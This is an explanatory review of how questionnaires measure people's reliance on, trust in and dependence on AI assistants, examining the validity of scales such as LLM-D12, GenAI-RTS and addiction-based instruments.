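# Validity of self-report instruments for measuring reliance on AI assistants

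## Reliance, trust, dependence and what makes a questionnaire valid

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions, write text and code, and give advice in conversation. Researchers mostly use questionnaires to measure how far people rely on these programs, trust them or depend on them. Respondents mark how strongly they agree with a set of statements, and researchers combine the answers into a score. Psychologists call each statement an item and the whole set a scale. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of the score. Validity matters here because researchers developed many of these questionnaires out of concern that people are losing the ability to manage without AI, and a score that measures something else is a poor basis for acting on that concern.

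Suppose a policy analyst, Nora, keeps an AI assistant open all day. It drafts her emails and summarizes the consultation responses she used to read in full. She asks it which of two conflicting cost estimates to believe and, in the evening, how to answer a difficult message from her sister. A colleague might say that Nora relies on the assistant, trusts it too much, can't do without it or is losing her autonomy. These are separate claims that would take different observations to settle, even if the colleague means roughly the same thing by each.

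| Term | Meaning | The question about Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | The behavior of using an assistant's output in one's own work or decisions | How much of what it writes goes into her emails and briefings? |
| Overreliance | Accepting output that is wrong, or delegating where doing so harms one's own aims | How often does she pass on a false summary, or hand over work that she needed to do herself? |
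| Trust | The attitude that an assistant will help one reach a goal under uncertainty | Does she expect a summary to be sound before she has checked it? |
| Dependence | A state in which a person functions worse, or feels unable to function, without the assistant | What happens to her and her work on a day when the service is down? |
| Autonomy loss | A decline in a person's ability to act without the assistant, to judge for themselves, or to stop using it | What could she do a year ago that she can't do now? |

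### Trust as attitude, reliance as behavior

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots, industrial controllers and other automation. In *Trust in automation*, a review of that research, Lee and See found that some researchers used "trust" to mean an expectation, others a willingness to be vulnerable, and others the state of being at risk. They resolved the confusion with a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior as far as circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, and trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

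People can also rely on a tool they distrust. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge with access to software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The judge distrusts the software after a bad experience but bases sentences on it anyway, either because there is no alternative or to shift the responsibility. Nora on a deadline may be in the same position, so even a perfect measure of her trust would not show what she does or whether she is right to do it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. They argue that trust measures do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. They also found that researchers still disagree about how to define appropriate reliance.

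Overreliance is also a behavior, but an observer needs some standard of error to identify it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with security holes in it. An observer can inspect the code, or compare Nora's summary with the consultation responses, but has no correct version of the message to her sister to check it against. For such open-ended uses, Ibrahim and colleagues propose counting it as overreliance when a person relied on the assistant and did not get the result they wanted. But good advice sometimes fails for reasons that have nothing to do with the adviser. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, instead defines overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. This definition doesn't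 require a right answer, but it brings overreliance very close to dependence.

Dependence needs separate treatment because it can exist even when every output is correct. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, classifies dependency by the user's distress or dysfunction when the AI is unavailable, regardless of whether the help was appropriate. Ibrahim and colleagues separate overreliance, meaning single failures of judgment, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of substituting the system's work for one's own thinking and learning. Either can occur without the other. Nora might check every line and never pass on an error, yet still be helpless during an outage. Or she might accept one disastrous figure in a month when she barely used the program.

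Dependence does not imply autonomy loss either, because loss is relative to what a person had before. If Nora never learned statistics and the assistant now runs her regressions, she functions worse without it than with it, but she has lost nothing she once had.

### Three parts of autonomy loss

First, a person can lose the ability to do a task without the assistant. Researchers can test for this by measuring unassisted performance, which is how well someone does the task when the assistant is unavailable. Not every such loss is alarming. Ibrahim and colleagues grant that people who get slower at mental arithmetic because they own calculators have lost a narrow skill to a very reliable tool. They worry more about the loss of writing, critical reasoning and judgment, which people need for many tasks, including checking what an assistant tells them.

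A person can lose independent judgment without losing skill. Nora may still write an excellent briefing unaided but no longer form a view on a disputed estimate until she has seen the assistant's. A writing test would not detect this. The loss is even harder to detect in life choices and ethical questions, where there is no agreed correct answer to compare her decisions with.

Freedom to stop means that a user can put the assistant away when she wants to. Heavy use alone doesn't show that she lacks this freedom, since she may use the assistant all day because she likes it and it saves her time. The evidence would have to come from occasions when she tried or wished to use it less and didn't manage to.

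All three involve change over time, and early changes are ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence on general-purpose AI, notes that it can be difficult to tell a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a persistent shift that affects autonomy. If Nora is slow on her first morning without the assistant and back to her old speed by the end of the week, she was out of practice. Before researchers write any items, they have to decide whether that counts as autonomy loss, which is partly a matter of definition.

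### How researchers make a scale

Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so researchers write several items about it and treat the answers as signs of a common source, which they call the construct. Several items work better than one because quirks in each item's wording partly cancel out. Boateng, Neilands and colleagues (2018), in *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, divide the work into nine steps, starting with a definition of the construct. Researchers then draw items from theory, existing scales and interviews with the kind of people who will answer them, and they should write at least twice as many as they mean to keep. Five to seven experts judge how well each item fits the definition. Five to fifteen people then answer the draft aloud in two or three rounds, explaining how they arrive at each answer. After that, researchers give the survey to ten respondents per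 item, or 200 to 300 people.

Projects often fall short of Boateng and colleagues' recommendations. For *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, Hossain and Nawmi (2026) began with 25 items, cut five on the advice of three faculty experts, and gave the remaining 20 to 382 undergraduates. The sample was large enough, but the item pool and the expert panel were both smaller than recommended.

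After collecting the answers, researchers use exploratory factor analysis to find a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that would account for the correlations among the items. Say 300 people answer twelve items, six about checking the assistant's output and six about unease during outages. If answers correlate within each set but hardly at all across the sets, the analysis will yield two factors. The researchers then name each factor by reading its items and deciding what they have in common. One team may call a factor "dependence" where another, with the same data, would call it "enthusiasm".

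In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers first specify how many factors there are and which items belong to each, then calculate how well that model reproduces the observed correlations. They need new data, from a separate sample or a later survey, because a model tends to fit the answers that suggested it. Even when a model fits well, others may fit equally well, so Hossain and Nawmi compared six models.

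Researchers also check retest reliability by giving the same people the same items again and correlating the two sets of scores. A low correlation means that the scale is noisy or that people have changed, and researchers can't tell which from the correlation alone. A high correlation is only partly reassuring, because a person who misjudges her own habits in March may misjudge them the same way in April.

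Measurement invariance is evidence that people with the same underlying level of a construct tend to give the same answers on a scale, whichever group they belong to and whenever they respond. Without it, two average scores may differ because people read the items differently.

### What Cronbach's alpha can and can't show

The statistic that papers report most readily is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, which is how strongly the items of a scale correlate with one another. In its standardized form alpha depends on only two quantities, the number of items *k* and the mean correlation *r* between pairs of items:

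α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For 12 items with a mean correlation of 0.35, the numerator is 12 × 0.35 = 4.2 and the denominator is 1 + 11 × 0.35 = 4.85, so alpha is about 0.87. Most researchers would regard that as good, but the correlation is modest, and alpha is high in large part because the scale has many items. With the same mean correlation, alpha would be 0.73 for five items and 0.93 for 24.

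The formula for alpha does not include the construct that the questionnaire is meant to measure. Twelve rewordings of "I use the assistant every day" would have an alpha close to 1, but they would measure frequency of use even if the questionnaire were titled "AI Dependence".

Alpha doesn't even show that the items measure one thing. The six items about checking could correlate at 0.77 with one another, as could the six about unease, with zero correlation between items from different sets. Twelve items make 66 pairs, 30 within a set and 36 across sets, so the mean correlation would be 30 × 0.77 / 66 = 0.35, and alpha would again be 0.87. The total score would then be the sum of two unrelated quantities, which a reader couldn't tell from alpha alone.

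### Five sources of evidence

The usual professional reference on validity is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. Psychologists had long divided validity into content, criterion and construct validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick objected that this treated them as separate types that could substitute for one another, and argued for a single concept that also covers the social consequences of using a score. The 2014 edition of the *Standards* likewise treats validity as a single concept, and lists five sources of evidence for it.

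Evidence from content concerns how well the items match the construct. A scale can cover too little, as when a dependence scale has items on how often people use an assistant but none on what happens when they can't. It can also cover too much, for example by including items on how enjoyable the assistant is.

Evidence from response processes concerns how people arrive at their answers. When Nora reads "I could manage without the assistant", she may remember last month's outage, imagine one, or pick the answer that a competent analyst should give. Interviews can reveal which of these a respondent did. Hossain and Nawmi interviewed 14 of their students, chosen from across the range of scores. One of Boateng and colleagues' conditions for a good item is that respondents have the information they need to answer it. Items about overreliance seem unlikely to meet that condition. Nora can perhaps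 say how often she uses the assistant's figures, but probably not how often she uses wrong ones, because she would mostly not have used them if she had known they were wrong.

Factor analysis, alpha and tests of measurement invariance provide evidence about a questionnaire's internal structure. Of the five sources of validity evidence, this is the easiest to obtain because it requires only the answers to the questionnaire.

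Testing how a questionnaire's scores relate to other variables requires data from outside the questionnaire. Convergent evidence is a strong correlation with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is a weak correlation with measures of different ones. If a trust scale and a dependence scale correlated at 0.8, that would suggest that both mostly measure how much people like the product. Convergence between two questionnaires is weak support because the same person fills in both, with the same blind spots. Comparison with logs or test performance is a stricter test. Hossain and Nawmi compared their scores with students' own reports of what they use AI to achieve in their writing, and they note that these reports do not measure independently assessed writing quality.

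The last source of validity evidence is the consequences of using the score. AERA, APA and NCME discuss a school district that tests children's readiness for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. The scores may predict quite accurately who will do well there, but the policy may still not be best for the children, since those with low scores might gain the most from attending. Similarly, a university could measure students' dependence on AI accurately and still not help those with high scores by restricting their access.

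For this reason the Standards reject the phrase "the validity of the test". Researchers validate an interpretation of a score for a particular use, and a new use needs its own evidence. Imagine that Nora's employer has a twelve-item dependence scale with an alpha of 0.87. To compare the averages of two departments, the employer needs evidence that the items measure dependence the same way in both. To call Nora dependent, it needs a cut-off and evidence that people above it function worse when the assistant is unavailable. To conclude that she is losing autonomy, it would need to measure her more than once, know that she understands the items the same way each time, and show that her score rises as her ability to work alone, her independent judgment, or her freedom to stop declines.

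## What the scales claim to measure and what their items ask

Before Nora's employer looks for a cut-off or plans a second round of measurement, someone could read the twelve items to check whether they are about dependence. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) did this for a whole field in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* They searched two bibliographic databases in July 2025 for studies of problematic use of generative AI and kept 37 of the 1,664 records they found. Three of the studies dated from 2023, 13 from 2024 and 21 from 2025. Seventeen came from China, and 20 studied college or university students. Almost all relied on questionnaires, and most surveyed people only once.

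### Stated constructs and item content

The reviewers first sorted the studies by what their authors said they were studying. Sixteen treated problematic use as an addiction or a compulsion. Nine were about cognitive overreliance, in which people let AI replace their own skills and thinking. Six were about emotional dependence, such as attachment to a chatbot or a feeling of being incomplete without it. Eight gave no explicit definition. (Two studies belong to two groups.)

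An author's choice of term did not reliably indicate which group a scale belonged to. Most authors wrote "dependence" and either defined it as addiction, overreliance or compulsive use, or left it undefined. In 2025, Frenkenberg and Hochman wrote that AI dependency was coming to be recognized as a form of behavioral addiction, while Li and colleagues wrote that dependence is generally less severe than addiction.

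Dagnino and colleagues then read the items and sorted the studies again, this time by content. Their cross-table covers 31 of the studies, three of which appear in it twice. In numbers, it looks like this:

| What the authors said they were studying | Items on addiction or compulsive use | Items on cognitive overreliance | Items on emotional dependence | Mixed or unclear items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
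| Addiction or compulsive use | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Cognitive overreliance | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Emotional dependence | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No definition | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Twenty-six of these studies stated a construct. Ten used items that matched it, eight used mixed or unclear items, and eight used items about something else. Addiction items appeared in studies of every construct, including four of the six on emotional dependence. In one study of overreliance, people with higher "AI dependency" scores did worse on creativity, problem solving and collaboration. The respondents had answered questions about addiction-like use, though a reader would take the result as evidence about delegating too much.

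The counts depend on how the reviewers sorted the items, and the reviewers acknowledge that others might have sorted them differently. They report 98 percent agreement between two people on which abstracts to include, but no agreement figure for sorting the items.

Morales-García and colleagues published the scale of Dependence on AI for university students in 2024. They adapted criteria for compulsive behavior from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, to produce five components: a feeling of vulnerability, concern about relevance and performance, a need to maintain an up-to-date image, seeking external validation, and fear of personal obsolescence. These are mostly worries about one's standing in a world with AI rather than reliance on it. A student who avoids AI because she fears it will make her degree worthless could score high on several of them, while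 a student who can't write a paragraph without ChatGPT, and doesn't mind, could score low.

Five studies from 2025 used this scale. Three defined their subject as compulsive use, one as addiction and one as overreliance, so their averages come from the same scale but are presented as measures of three different things. Dagnino and colleagues classified the items in one of these studies as cognitive overreliance and those in three others as mixed or unclear. Either the studies used different versions of the scale, or its items are hard to classify.

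One of the five also related dependence to AI anxiety, although some of its dependence items were themselves about AI anxiety. Overlap like this produces a correlation on its own. If half the variance in a dependence score comes from anxiety items and the other half from items unrelated to anxiety, the score will correlate with anxiety at 1/√2, or about 0.71.

### One answer, three meanings

A scale can also mix constructs within a single score. In a study of college students' "AI dependence" in learning, Dagnino and colleagues found items about loss of control ("I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT"), attachment ("ChatGPT is like an intimate friend"), and preference ("I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information"). A satisfied user could endorse the preference items.

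Separating the items by topic would not remove all the ambiguity, because people can give the same answer to an item for different reasons. If Nora agrees with an item from that scale, her answer could mean that the assistant is useful to her, that using it has become a habit, or that she can no longer manage well without it.

| Item | Usefulness | Habit | Impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" | It finds the right passage faster than a search engine | Its window is already open | She can no longer track down a source herself |
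| "I would feel uncomfortable without ChatGPT" | She has a deadline at five and would have to do the slow parts by hand | Her morning would feel out of order | She can't begin a briefing alone |
| "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" | There is always another job that it does well | She opens it without deciding to | She has tried to cut down and failed |

All three versions of Nora would get the same score, but only the one in the last column has a problem her employer should worry about. Dagnino and colleagues make the same distinction, comparing much of what researchers label AI dependence to the use of calculators and search engines. They argue that use becomes problematic when it brings impaired functioning, loss of control or distress, and recommend that new scales measure these harms separately from intensity of use.

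Some evidence suggests that the innocent reading is common, at least among professionals. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners, mainly to learn about the range of their experiences. Most of the dependence respondents described was functional, in that AI had become part of their routine because it saved time. Many turned to it before documentation or colleagues but still verified its output. These people would presumably score high on an item about preferring AI.

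*Development and Validation of the Generative AI Engagement Scale* describes an instrument, given to 414 people, that partly separates these meanings. It has one subscale for how often people use generative AI and another for how they interact with it, for instance how precisely they phrase requests, but neither covers impairment.

### LLM-D12: practical and social dependency

Four instruments from 2025 and 2026 have more carefully defined constructs than most in the review. In *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) set out to measure dependency on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, without basing the scale on symptoms of addiction. They recruited people in the UK online, included only those who used an LLM almost daily or said they depended on one significantly, and analyzed 526 responses.

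The scale began with 26 items on four topics: personal relevance, one-sided emotional bonds, productivity, and reliance in decision-making. Exploratory analysis of one half of the sample left twelve items in two factors, and confirmatory analysis of the other half supported that structure. The factors are instrumental dependency, with items such as "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy", and relationship dependency, with items such as "I share details about my private life with it".

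Cronbach's alpha was 0.84 for the instrumental items and 0.91 for the relationship items. Repetition raises the second figure somewhat, since two of the six relationship items begin with the same words, "It helps me feel less alone". The case for two separate dependencies is reasonable, because a two-factor model fit much better than a single-factor model. However, the instrumental items only narrowly passed another check. They shared on average 50.4 percent of their variance with their own factor, while the two factors shared 50.3 percent with each other.

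Yankouskaya and colleagues checked the scale against other questionnaires. People with high instrumental scores also tended to trust their LLM, to have a favorable attitude toward AI, and to score high on internet addiction. These variables, together with fear of AI and enjoyment of effortful thinking, accounted for 36 percent of the variance in instrumental dependency and 20 percent in relationship dependency. These results fit the theory, but they would also fit a scale that partly measures how much people like the product. The study did not test whether high scorers manage worse without an LLM.

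The first draft did contain an item about performing equally well without the LLM. It was one of eight items worded in reverse, so that agreement meant less dependency. The researchers removed seven of the eight after an early check of whether people who were more dependent overall tended to give the more dependent answer. Yankouskaya and colleagues note that several of the discarded items resembled symptoms of internet addiction, and they take this as a sign that LLM dependency is something different. The reversed wording is at least as good an explanation. Respondents often have trouble with reversed items, so all seven may well have failed for that reason.

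One of the seven items originally said that the respondent spent more time on the LLM than planned. After a pilot with 27 people, the researchers reversed it to make it less confrontational. The final version said that respondents spent exactly the time they needed and had the conversations they needed, so its failure is weak evidence about whether people lose track of time.

Yankouskaya and colleagues hold that a high score does not necessarily indicate dysfunction, but they define instrumental dependency as a form of overreliance. None of the twelve items is about accepting wrong output or delegating in ways that harm the user. The instrumental items cover habitual use for decisions and a loss of ease or confidence without the AI assistant, so the subscale is closer to measuring a mix of reliance and felt dependence.

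### The Generative AI Dependency Scale: harm in the definition

*Generative artificial intelligence dependency*, a master's thesis by Goh (2025), treats harm as part of dependency. Its Generative AI Dependency Scale has three factors (cognitive preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal), which together form a general dependency score. Goh developed the scale over six studies with 1,223 people in the United States and Singapore. Scores were fairly stable on retest, and the scale showed scalar invariance across sex and culture, which supports comparing average scores between those groups.

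*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of measures for competent AI use, accordingly says this scale describes a maladaptive pattern and separates it from measures of how skillfully people rely on AI. That makes it a better candidate than LLM-D12 for finding people with a problem.

The supporting correlations need careful interpretation. Scores rose with those on an existing AI addiction scale, which shows that the two questionnaires give similar results. They also rose with procrastination, loneliness and everyday lapses of attention and memory, and fell with task performance and critical thinking. The score already includes negative consequences, so some association with bad outcomes may be built in, as with the anxiety items above. To report a negative consequence, a respondent must also have worked out that AI caused it. Nora may know that she has become slower at reading long documents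 but not whether this is because of the assistant, her workload or poor sleep.

### Hou and colleagues: behavior in a task just finished

Other researchers have asked about behavior instead of dependence. In *Measuring undergraduate students' reliance on generative AI during problem-solving*, Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure reliance on AI for problems with no clearly correct answer, so they asked students what they had done with the AI in an activity they had just completed, without tying the answers to an outcome.

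The respondents were first- and second-year students on a digital literacy course. From 800 responses after an activity that involved coding a 3D maze, the researchers extracted four factors:

- Reflective use is revising prompts, reading the responses critically and using AI to improve one's own draft.
- Cautious use is looking for errors and sometimes discarding the output.
- Thoughtless use is copying the task description into the AI, or pasting its output into the solution without major changes.
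- Collaborative use is discussing the output with group mates and correcting it together.

The same structure adequately fit another 730 responses from the maze activity and 1,173 from a policy-drafting activity. Such questions are easier to answer than questions about dependence. Nora would struggle to say whether she depends on the assistant, but she could probably remember whether she pasted in a paragraph an hour ago.

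Students scored higher on reflective, thoughtless and collaborative use in the maze activity than in policy drafting. Reflective and thoughtless use were most likely both higher because students used AI more for coding, which gave them more opportunities for each. A score therefore describes a student in a particular task, and one activity is not enough to call someone a thoughtless user.

Hou and colleagues compared high-scoring groups' answers with their chat histories, a check few scale developers have made. They say future work should extend the check to other students, and that the scale may not fully capture cautious use.

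### GenAI-RTS: types defined in advance

Hossain and Nawmi defined four types of reliance on AI in academic writing before they wrote any items for their Generative AI Reliance Types Scale (GenAI-RTS), whereas Hou and colleagues let factors emerge and then named them. Strategic reliance is planned use with checking. Instrumental reliance is delegating limited jobs, such as rephrasing or condensing, while the writer keeps the substantive work. Dependent reliance is outsourcing the work wholesale and accepting the output uncritically. Dialogic reliance is developing ideas in conversation with the AI.

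Hossain and Nawmi split strategic reliance into two factors, deliberate use and critical evaluation, because this fit the answers of the 382 students better. The comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90, was 0.80 with strategic reliance as a single factor and 0.92 with the split, which was in one of their prespecified models. The students reported far more checking (an average of 5.1 on a seven-point scale) than planning (3.5). The resulting five factors showed scalar invariance across gender, between first-generation students and others, and between students in science and technology and those in other subjects.

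Hossain and Nawmi interpret the correlation of −0.09 between critical evaluation and dependent reliance as a sign of the theoretical opposition between vigilance and outsourcing, but opposites should have a strong negative correlation. The critical evaluation items include verifying facts in AI text, and the dependent reliance items include rarely questioning its accuracy, yet students' answers to one set barely predicted their answers to the other. Amount of use may again be the reason. A student who hardly uses AI has little AI text to verify or to accept unchecked, so she may disagree with both statements, while a heavy user has occasion to agree with both. That would push the correlation upward and hide an opposition that exists among students who use AI equally often.

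The dependent subscale also departs from its developers' own distinction between dependent reliance, a behavior, and dependence, a psychological state with emotional entanglement. Three of the four items describe behavior: accepting output by default, incorporating suggestions with minimal revision, and rarely questioning accuracy. The fourth, which begins "I feel uneasy starting a writing task without first consulting generative AI tools", describes a feeling. The four items correlate well enough to form one factor, but a teacher would respond differently to unease than to unchecked copying.

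### Dependent use in the past tense

Interviews with 14 students who had completed the GenAI-RTS are rare evidence of how people with different scores describe their own habits. Seven of the students said they used to outsource work to AI on a large scale with little oversight. One student, whom Hossain and Nawmi call Destiny, said, "I used to use AI to do almost all of my assignments", and explained that she stopped when she realized she wasn't learning anything. None of the 14 reported using AI uncritically at the time of the interview.

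The survey showed a similar pattern. Dependent reliance had the lowest average of the five factors, 2.6 out of 7, and was the highest score for only 17 of the 382 students. Hossain and Nawmi suggest that students may have been reluctant to admit current behavior that others view negatively, that their behavior may have changed, or both. They conclude that the scale may underestimate dependent reliance. The interviews can't show which explanation is right because they include no independent record of what the students were doing.

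The interview protocol may have contributed to the pattern. Interviewers began with a neutral question about a recent assignment. Later they told each student which type of reliance the survey had assigned them and asked whether the description fit. They also asked where the student drew the line between using AI as a helpful tool and relying on it too much, and whether AI was more of a thinking partner, a productivity tool or a crutch. A student who has just heard that a researcher classifies her as dependent has a reason to describe that behavior as something she used to do. The label was also too simple, since all 14 students described several patterns that varied with the task.

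One participant, a student, limited AI use out of fear after a disputed accusation of academic misconduct. On the items about deliberate use, this student could give the same answers as someone who limited AI use as a considered learning strategy.

### The same name for different things, and different names for the same thing

Psychologists speak of the jingle fallacy when two scales have the same name but measure different constructs. For example, "instrumental" in GenAI-RTS means delegating limited writing jobs while keeping the real thinking, but in LLM-D12 it covers unease and lower confidence when making decisions without the LLM. A student who uses AI only to shorten her sources would score high on some of the GenAI-RTS items and could score very low on the LLM-D12 ones. Pooling results on "instrumental" use of AI would therefore average two different constructs.

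The term "functional dependence" is used even less consistently. Among the software practitioners, it meant routine, efficient use. Li and colleagues, in their scale of dependence on LLMs, use it for a factor that Dagnino and colleagues describe as largely trust in AI output. In addiction research it means dependence that impairs functioning, but Li and colleagues place such impairment under a different factor, "existential dependence". Dagnino and colleagues describe this second factor as withdrawal, tolerance and impairment, whereas Yankouskaya and colleagues emphasize identity, emotional regulation and companionship.

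The meaning of "reliance" also varies. Hou and colleagues use it for specific behaviors in a specific task. Kazmi, Ahmad and Siddique, in *Development and Validation of ChatGPT Reliance Scale*, surveyed 1,000 students in Pakistan about the many ways they use ChatGPT, prompted by concerns that ranged from originality to procrastination. De Souza Santos and colleagues define overreliance as excessive trust that leads people to skip verification, but they report patterns of overreliance among practitioners who went to AI first and continued to verify.

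The reverse error, the jangle fallacy, is to treat scales as measuring different constructs because they have different names. Discomfort at being without AI is a good example:

| Source | Where discomfort without AI is filed |
|---|---|
| Yankouskaya and colleagues | Instrumental dependency |
| Goh | Withdrawal |
| Hossain and Nawmi | Dependent reliance |
| Li and colleagues' scale | Existential dependence |
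| Dagnino and colleagues, on "I would feel uncomfortable without ChatGPT" | Emotional attachment |

A researcher who gave two of these scales to the same people might report that instrumental dependency predicts withdrawal, when the result is partly due to people answering similar questions similarly. Hossain and Nawmi themselves identify another matching pair, their "dependent reliance" and what Hou and colleagues call "thoughtless use." A literature search for only one of these terms would miss studies that use the other.

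Goh's Generative AI Dependency Scale is a different instrument from the one described in *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale*, despite their nearly identical names. That paper distinguishes dependence on generative AI from internet and phone dependence by its effects on critical thinking, creativity and decision-making.

Researchers could detect both errors by giving two scales to the same people and accounting for measurement noise. The highest correlation to expect between two scales with reliabilities *a* and *b* is √(a·b). Using alpha as the reliability, the ceiling for the instrumental subscale of LLM-D12 (0.84) and the dependent subscale of GenAI-RTS (0.88) is √(0.84 × 0.88), or about 0.86. A correlation of 0.80 would therefore mean that the two subscales measure almost the same thing despite their names, while 0.30 would mean that they measure clearly different things. Dagnino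 and colleagues recommend systematic comparisons of existing scales before researchers develop many more.

### The case for starting broad

The early scales can reasonably be defended. In 2023 nobody knew whether unchecked copying, discomfort without AI and attachment to a chatbot were separate phenomena or aspects of one. By starting with a broad pool of items rather than a narrow definition, researchers could reduce the risk of missing something relevant and use the answers to see which items belonged together. Confusion over terms is also normal in a new field.

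Dagnino and colleagues accept part of this. They don't want researchers to settle on a single definition yet, and they suspect that the cognitive and emotional sides are connected, because people who adopt AI for practical reasons may gradually become attached to it. A scale with only cognitive items would miss this attachment. But they think the problem is not just terminology, because many teams took their criteria from addiction research and so assumed what kind of problem reliance is.

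The newer instruments support the defence in one important respect. Yankouskaya and colleagues started with four topics and ended with two factors that are at least partly distinct. Stronger support comes from Hossain and Nawmi, who found that planning one's use of AI is separate from checking its output. This resembles the division between reflective and cautious use that Hou and colleagues had found. These last two teams worked in different countries with different tasks, and one started from theory and the other from data, so the similarity is less likely to be an accident of wording.

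This defence supports starting with a broad pool of items, but not combining them all into one total. A researcher can ask about loss of control, attachment and preference in one questionnaire and still report a separate score for each. The defence also assumes that broad scales are provisional, but the five studies that adopted the Dependence on AI scale in 2025 used it as a finished measure.

A broad initial set of items is of little use if item selection removes the content that matters most. LLM-D12 lost its item on performing equally well without the LLM. In GenAI-RTS, the only one of the 20 items about avoiding AI had a loading of 0.25 on its factor, while all the others had loadings of at least 0.66. Hossain and Nawmi recommend replacing it or rewording it to be about engagement, like the rest of its factor. Each decision makes statistical sense, because items about managing without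 AI or holding back from it correlate poorly with items about using it. But selecting items for how well they correlate tends to remove those that address two of the three parts of autonomy, ability without the assistant and freedom to put it away.

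## Questionnaires built on addiction criteria

Many questionnaires about AI consist largely of items that researchers first wrote about gambling, video games, smartphones or social media. Dagnino and colleagues found addiction items even in studies meant to measure something else. Borrowed items work well only if a sign of trouble in a gambler is also a sign of trouble in someone who uses an assistant all day.

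### From gambling to chatbots

Researchers turned seven diagnostic criteria for pathological gambling into a 21-item Gaming Addiction Scale and later cut it to seven items. A teenager today might be given one of these items, as in *The link between problematic internet use, problematic gaming, and psychological distress*. The DSM-5 then listed Internet Gaming Disorder as a condition for further study. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists its nine criteria: preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, loss of control, loss of other interests, continued use despite known problems, deceiving others about the amount of play, escapism, and functional loss. A player has to meet at least five within 12 months.

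The psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed a shorter list that was meant to fit any behavioral addiction. It has six components:

- Salience: the activity dominates a person's thoughts.
- Tolerance: the person needs more of it for the same effect.
- Withdrawal: stopping or cutting down brings unpleasant feelings.
- Mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel.
- Conflict: it interferes with other activities or relationships.
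- Relapse: attempts to cut down fail.

The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale has one item for each component of addiction, such as "I spend a lot of time thinking about or planning to use social media". Hu and colleagues adapted it into a six-item scale of problematic conversational AI use, according to *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Other teams then replaced "conversational AI" with "generative AI" (GAI). The relapse item in *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use*, a survey of 677 people, is "I tried to cut down on the use of GAI without success". The tolerance item in *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* is "I felt an urge to use GAI more and more". *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence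 Scale* adapted a ten-item smartphone scale by replacing the smartphone wording and changing several items to suit school students.

Rewording an old scale is quick and makes it easier to compare AI assistants with earlier technologies. But a criterion can mean something different when applied to a new activity. Spending hours planning how to use a slot machine probably indicates a problem, but planning how to use an assistant for that long may be part of managing a project. Zhang, Leng and Xu count agreement with "I intend to increase my usage of GAI to enhance performance" toward dependence, although an employee could agree because her manager had told her to use it more. *Is GPT Use Associated with Addiction?* (2025) surveyed 22 graduate students who used GPT extensively for research, and their answers suggested mood modification, tolerance and withdrawal. Many of them also considered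 GPT essential to their work, which would be enough to make them use it more and miss it when it was gone.

### Three scales and their scores

Three of the better-known instruments differ in length, answer format and structure:

| Scale | Items and answers | Possible totals | Factors | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 items, answered 1 to 4 | 11 to 44 | One | 1,040 adults in Taiwan |
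| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | 20 items, answered 1 to 6 | 20 to 120 | Four | 547 Chinese college students, then another 687 |
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8 items, answered 1 to 7 | 8 to 56 | One | 200 students in Paraguay (Spanish version) |

Yu, Chen and Yang modeled the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, published in 2024, on Internet Gaming Disorder. Vasiliu's 2026 review of the field, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reports that the scale had high internal consistency and good retest reliability. Scores rose with depression and with time spent on ChatGPT, and men scored higher than women. The link with depression is expected if the scale detects a real problem. The link with time is less informative, because people who use ChatGPT heavily for work also spend a lot of time on it.

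Vasiliu's review gives the possible totals as 11 to 55, which can't be right for eleven items with a highest answer of 4, because a maximum of 55 would need a fifth answer option. In *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026) are also inconsistent, mentioning a five-point format in the abstract but answers from 1 to 4 in their description of the scale. The difference matters when comparing studies, because a total of 33 means an average answer of 3, which is agreement on a four-point scale but the neutral midpoint on a five-point one.

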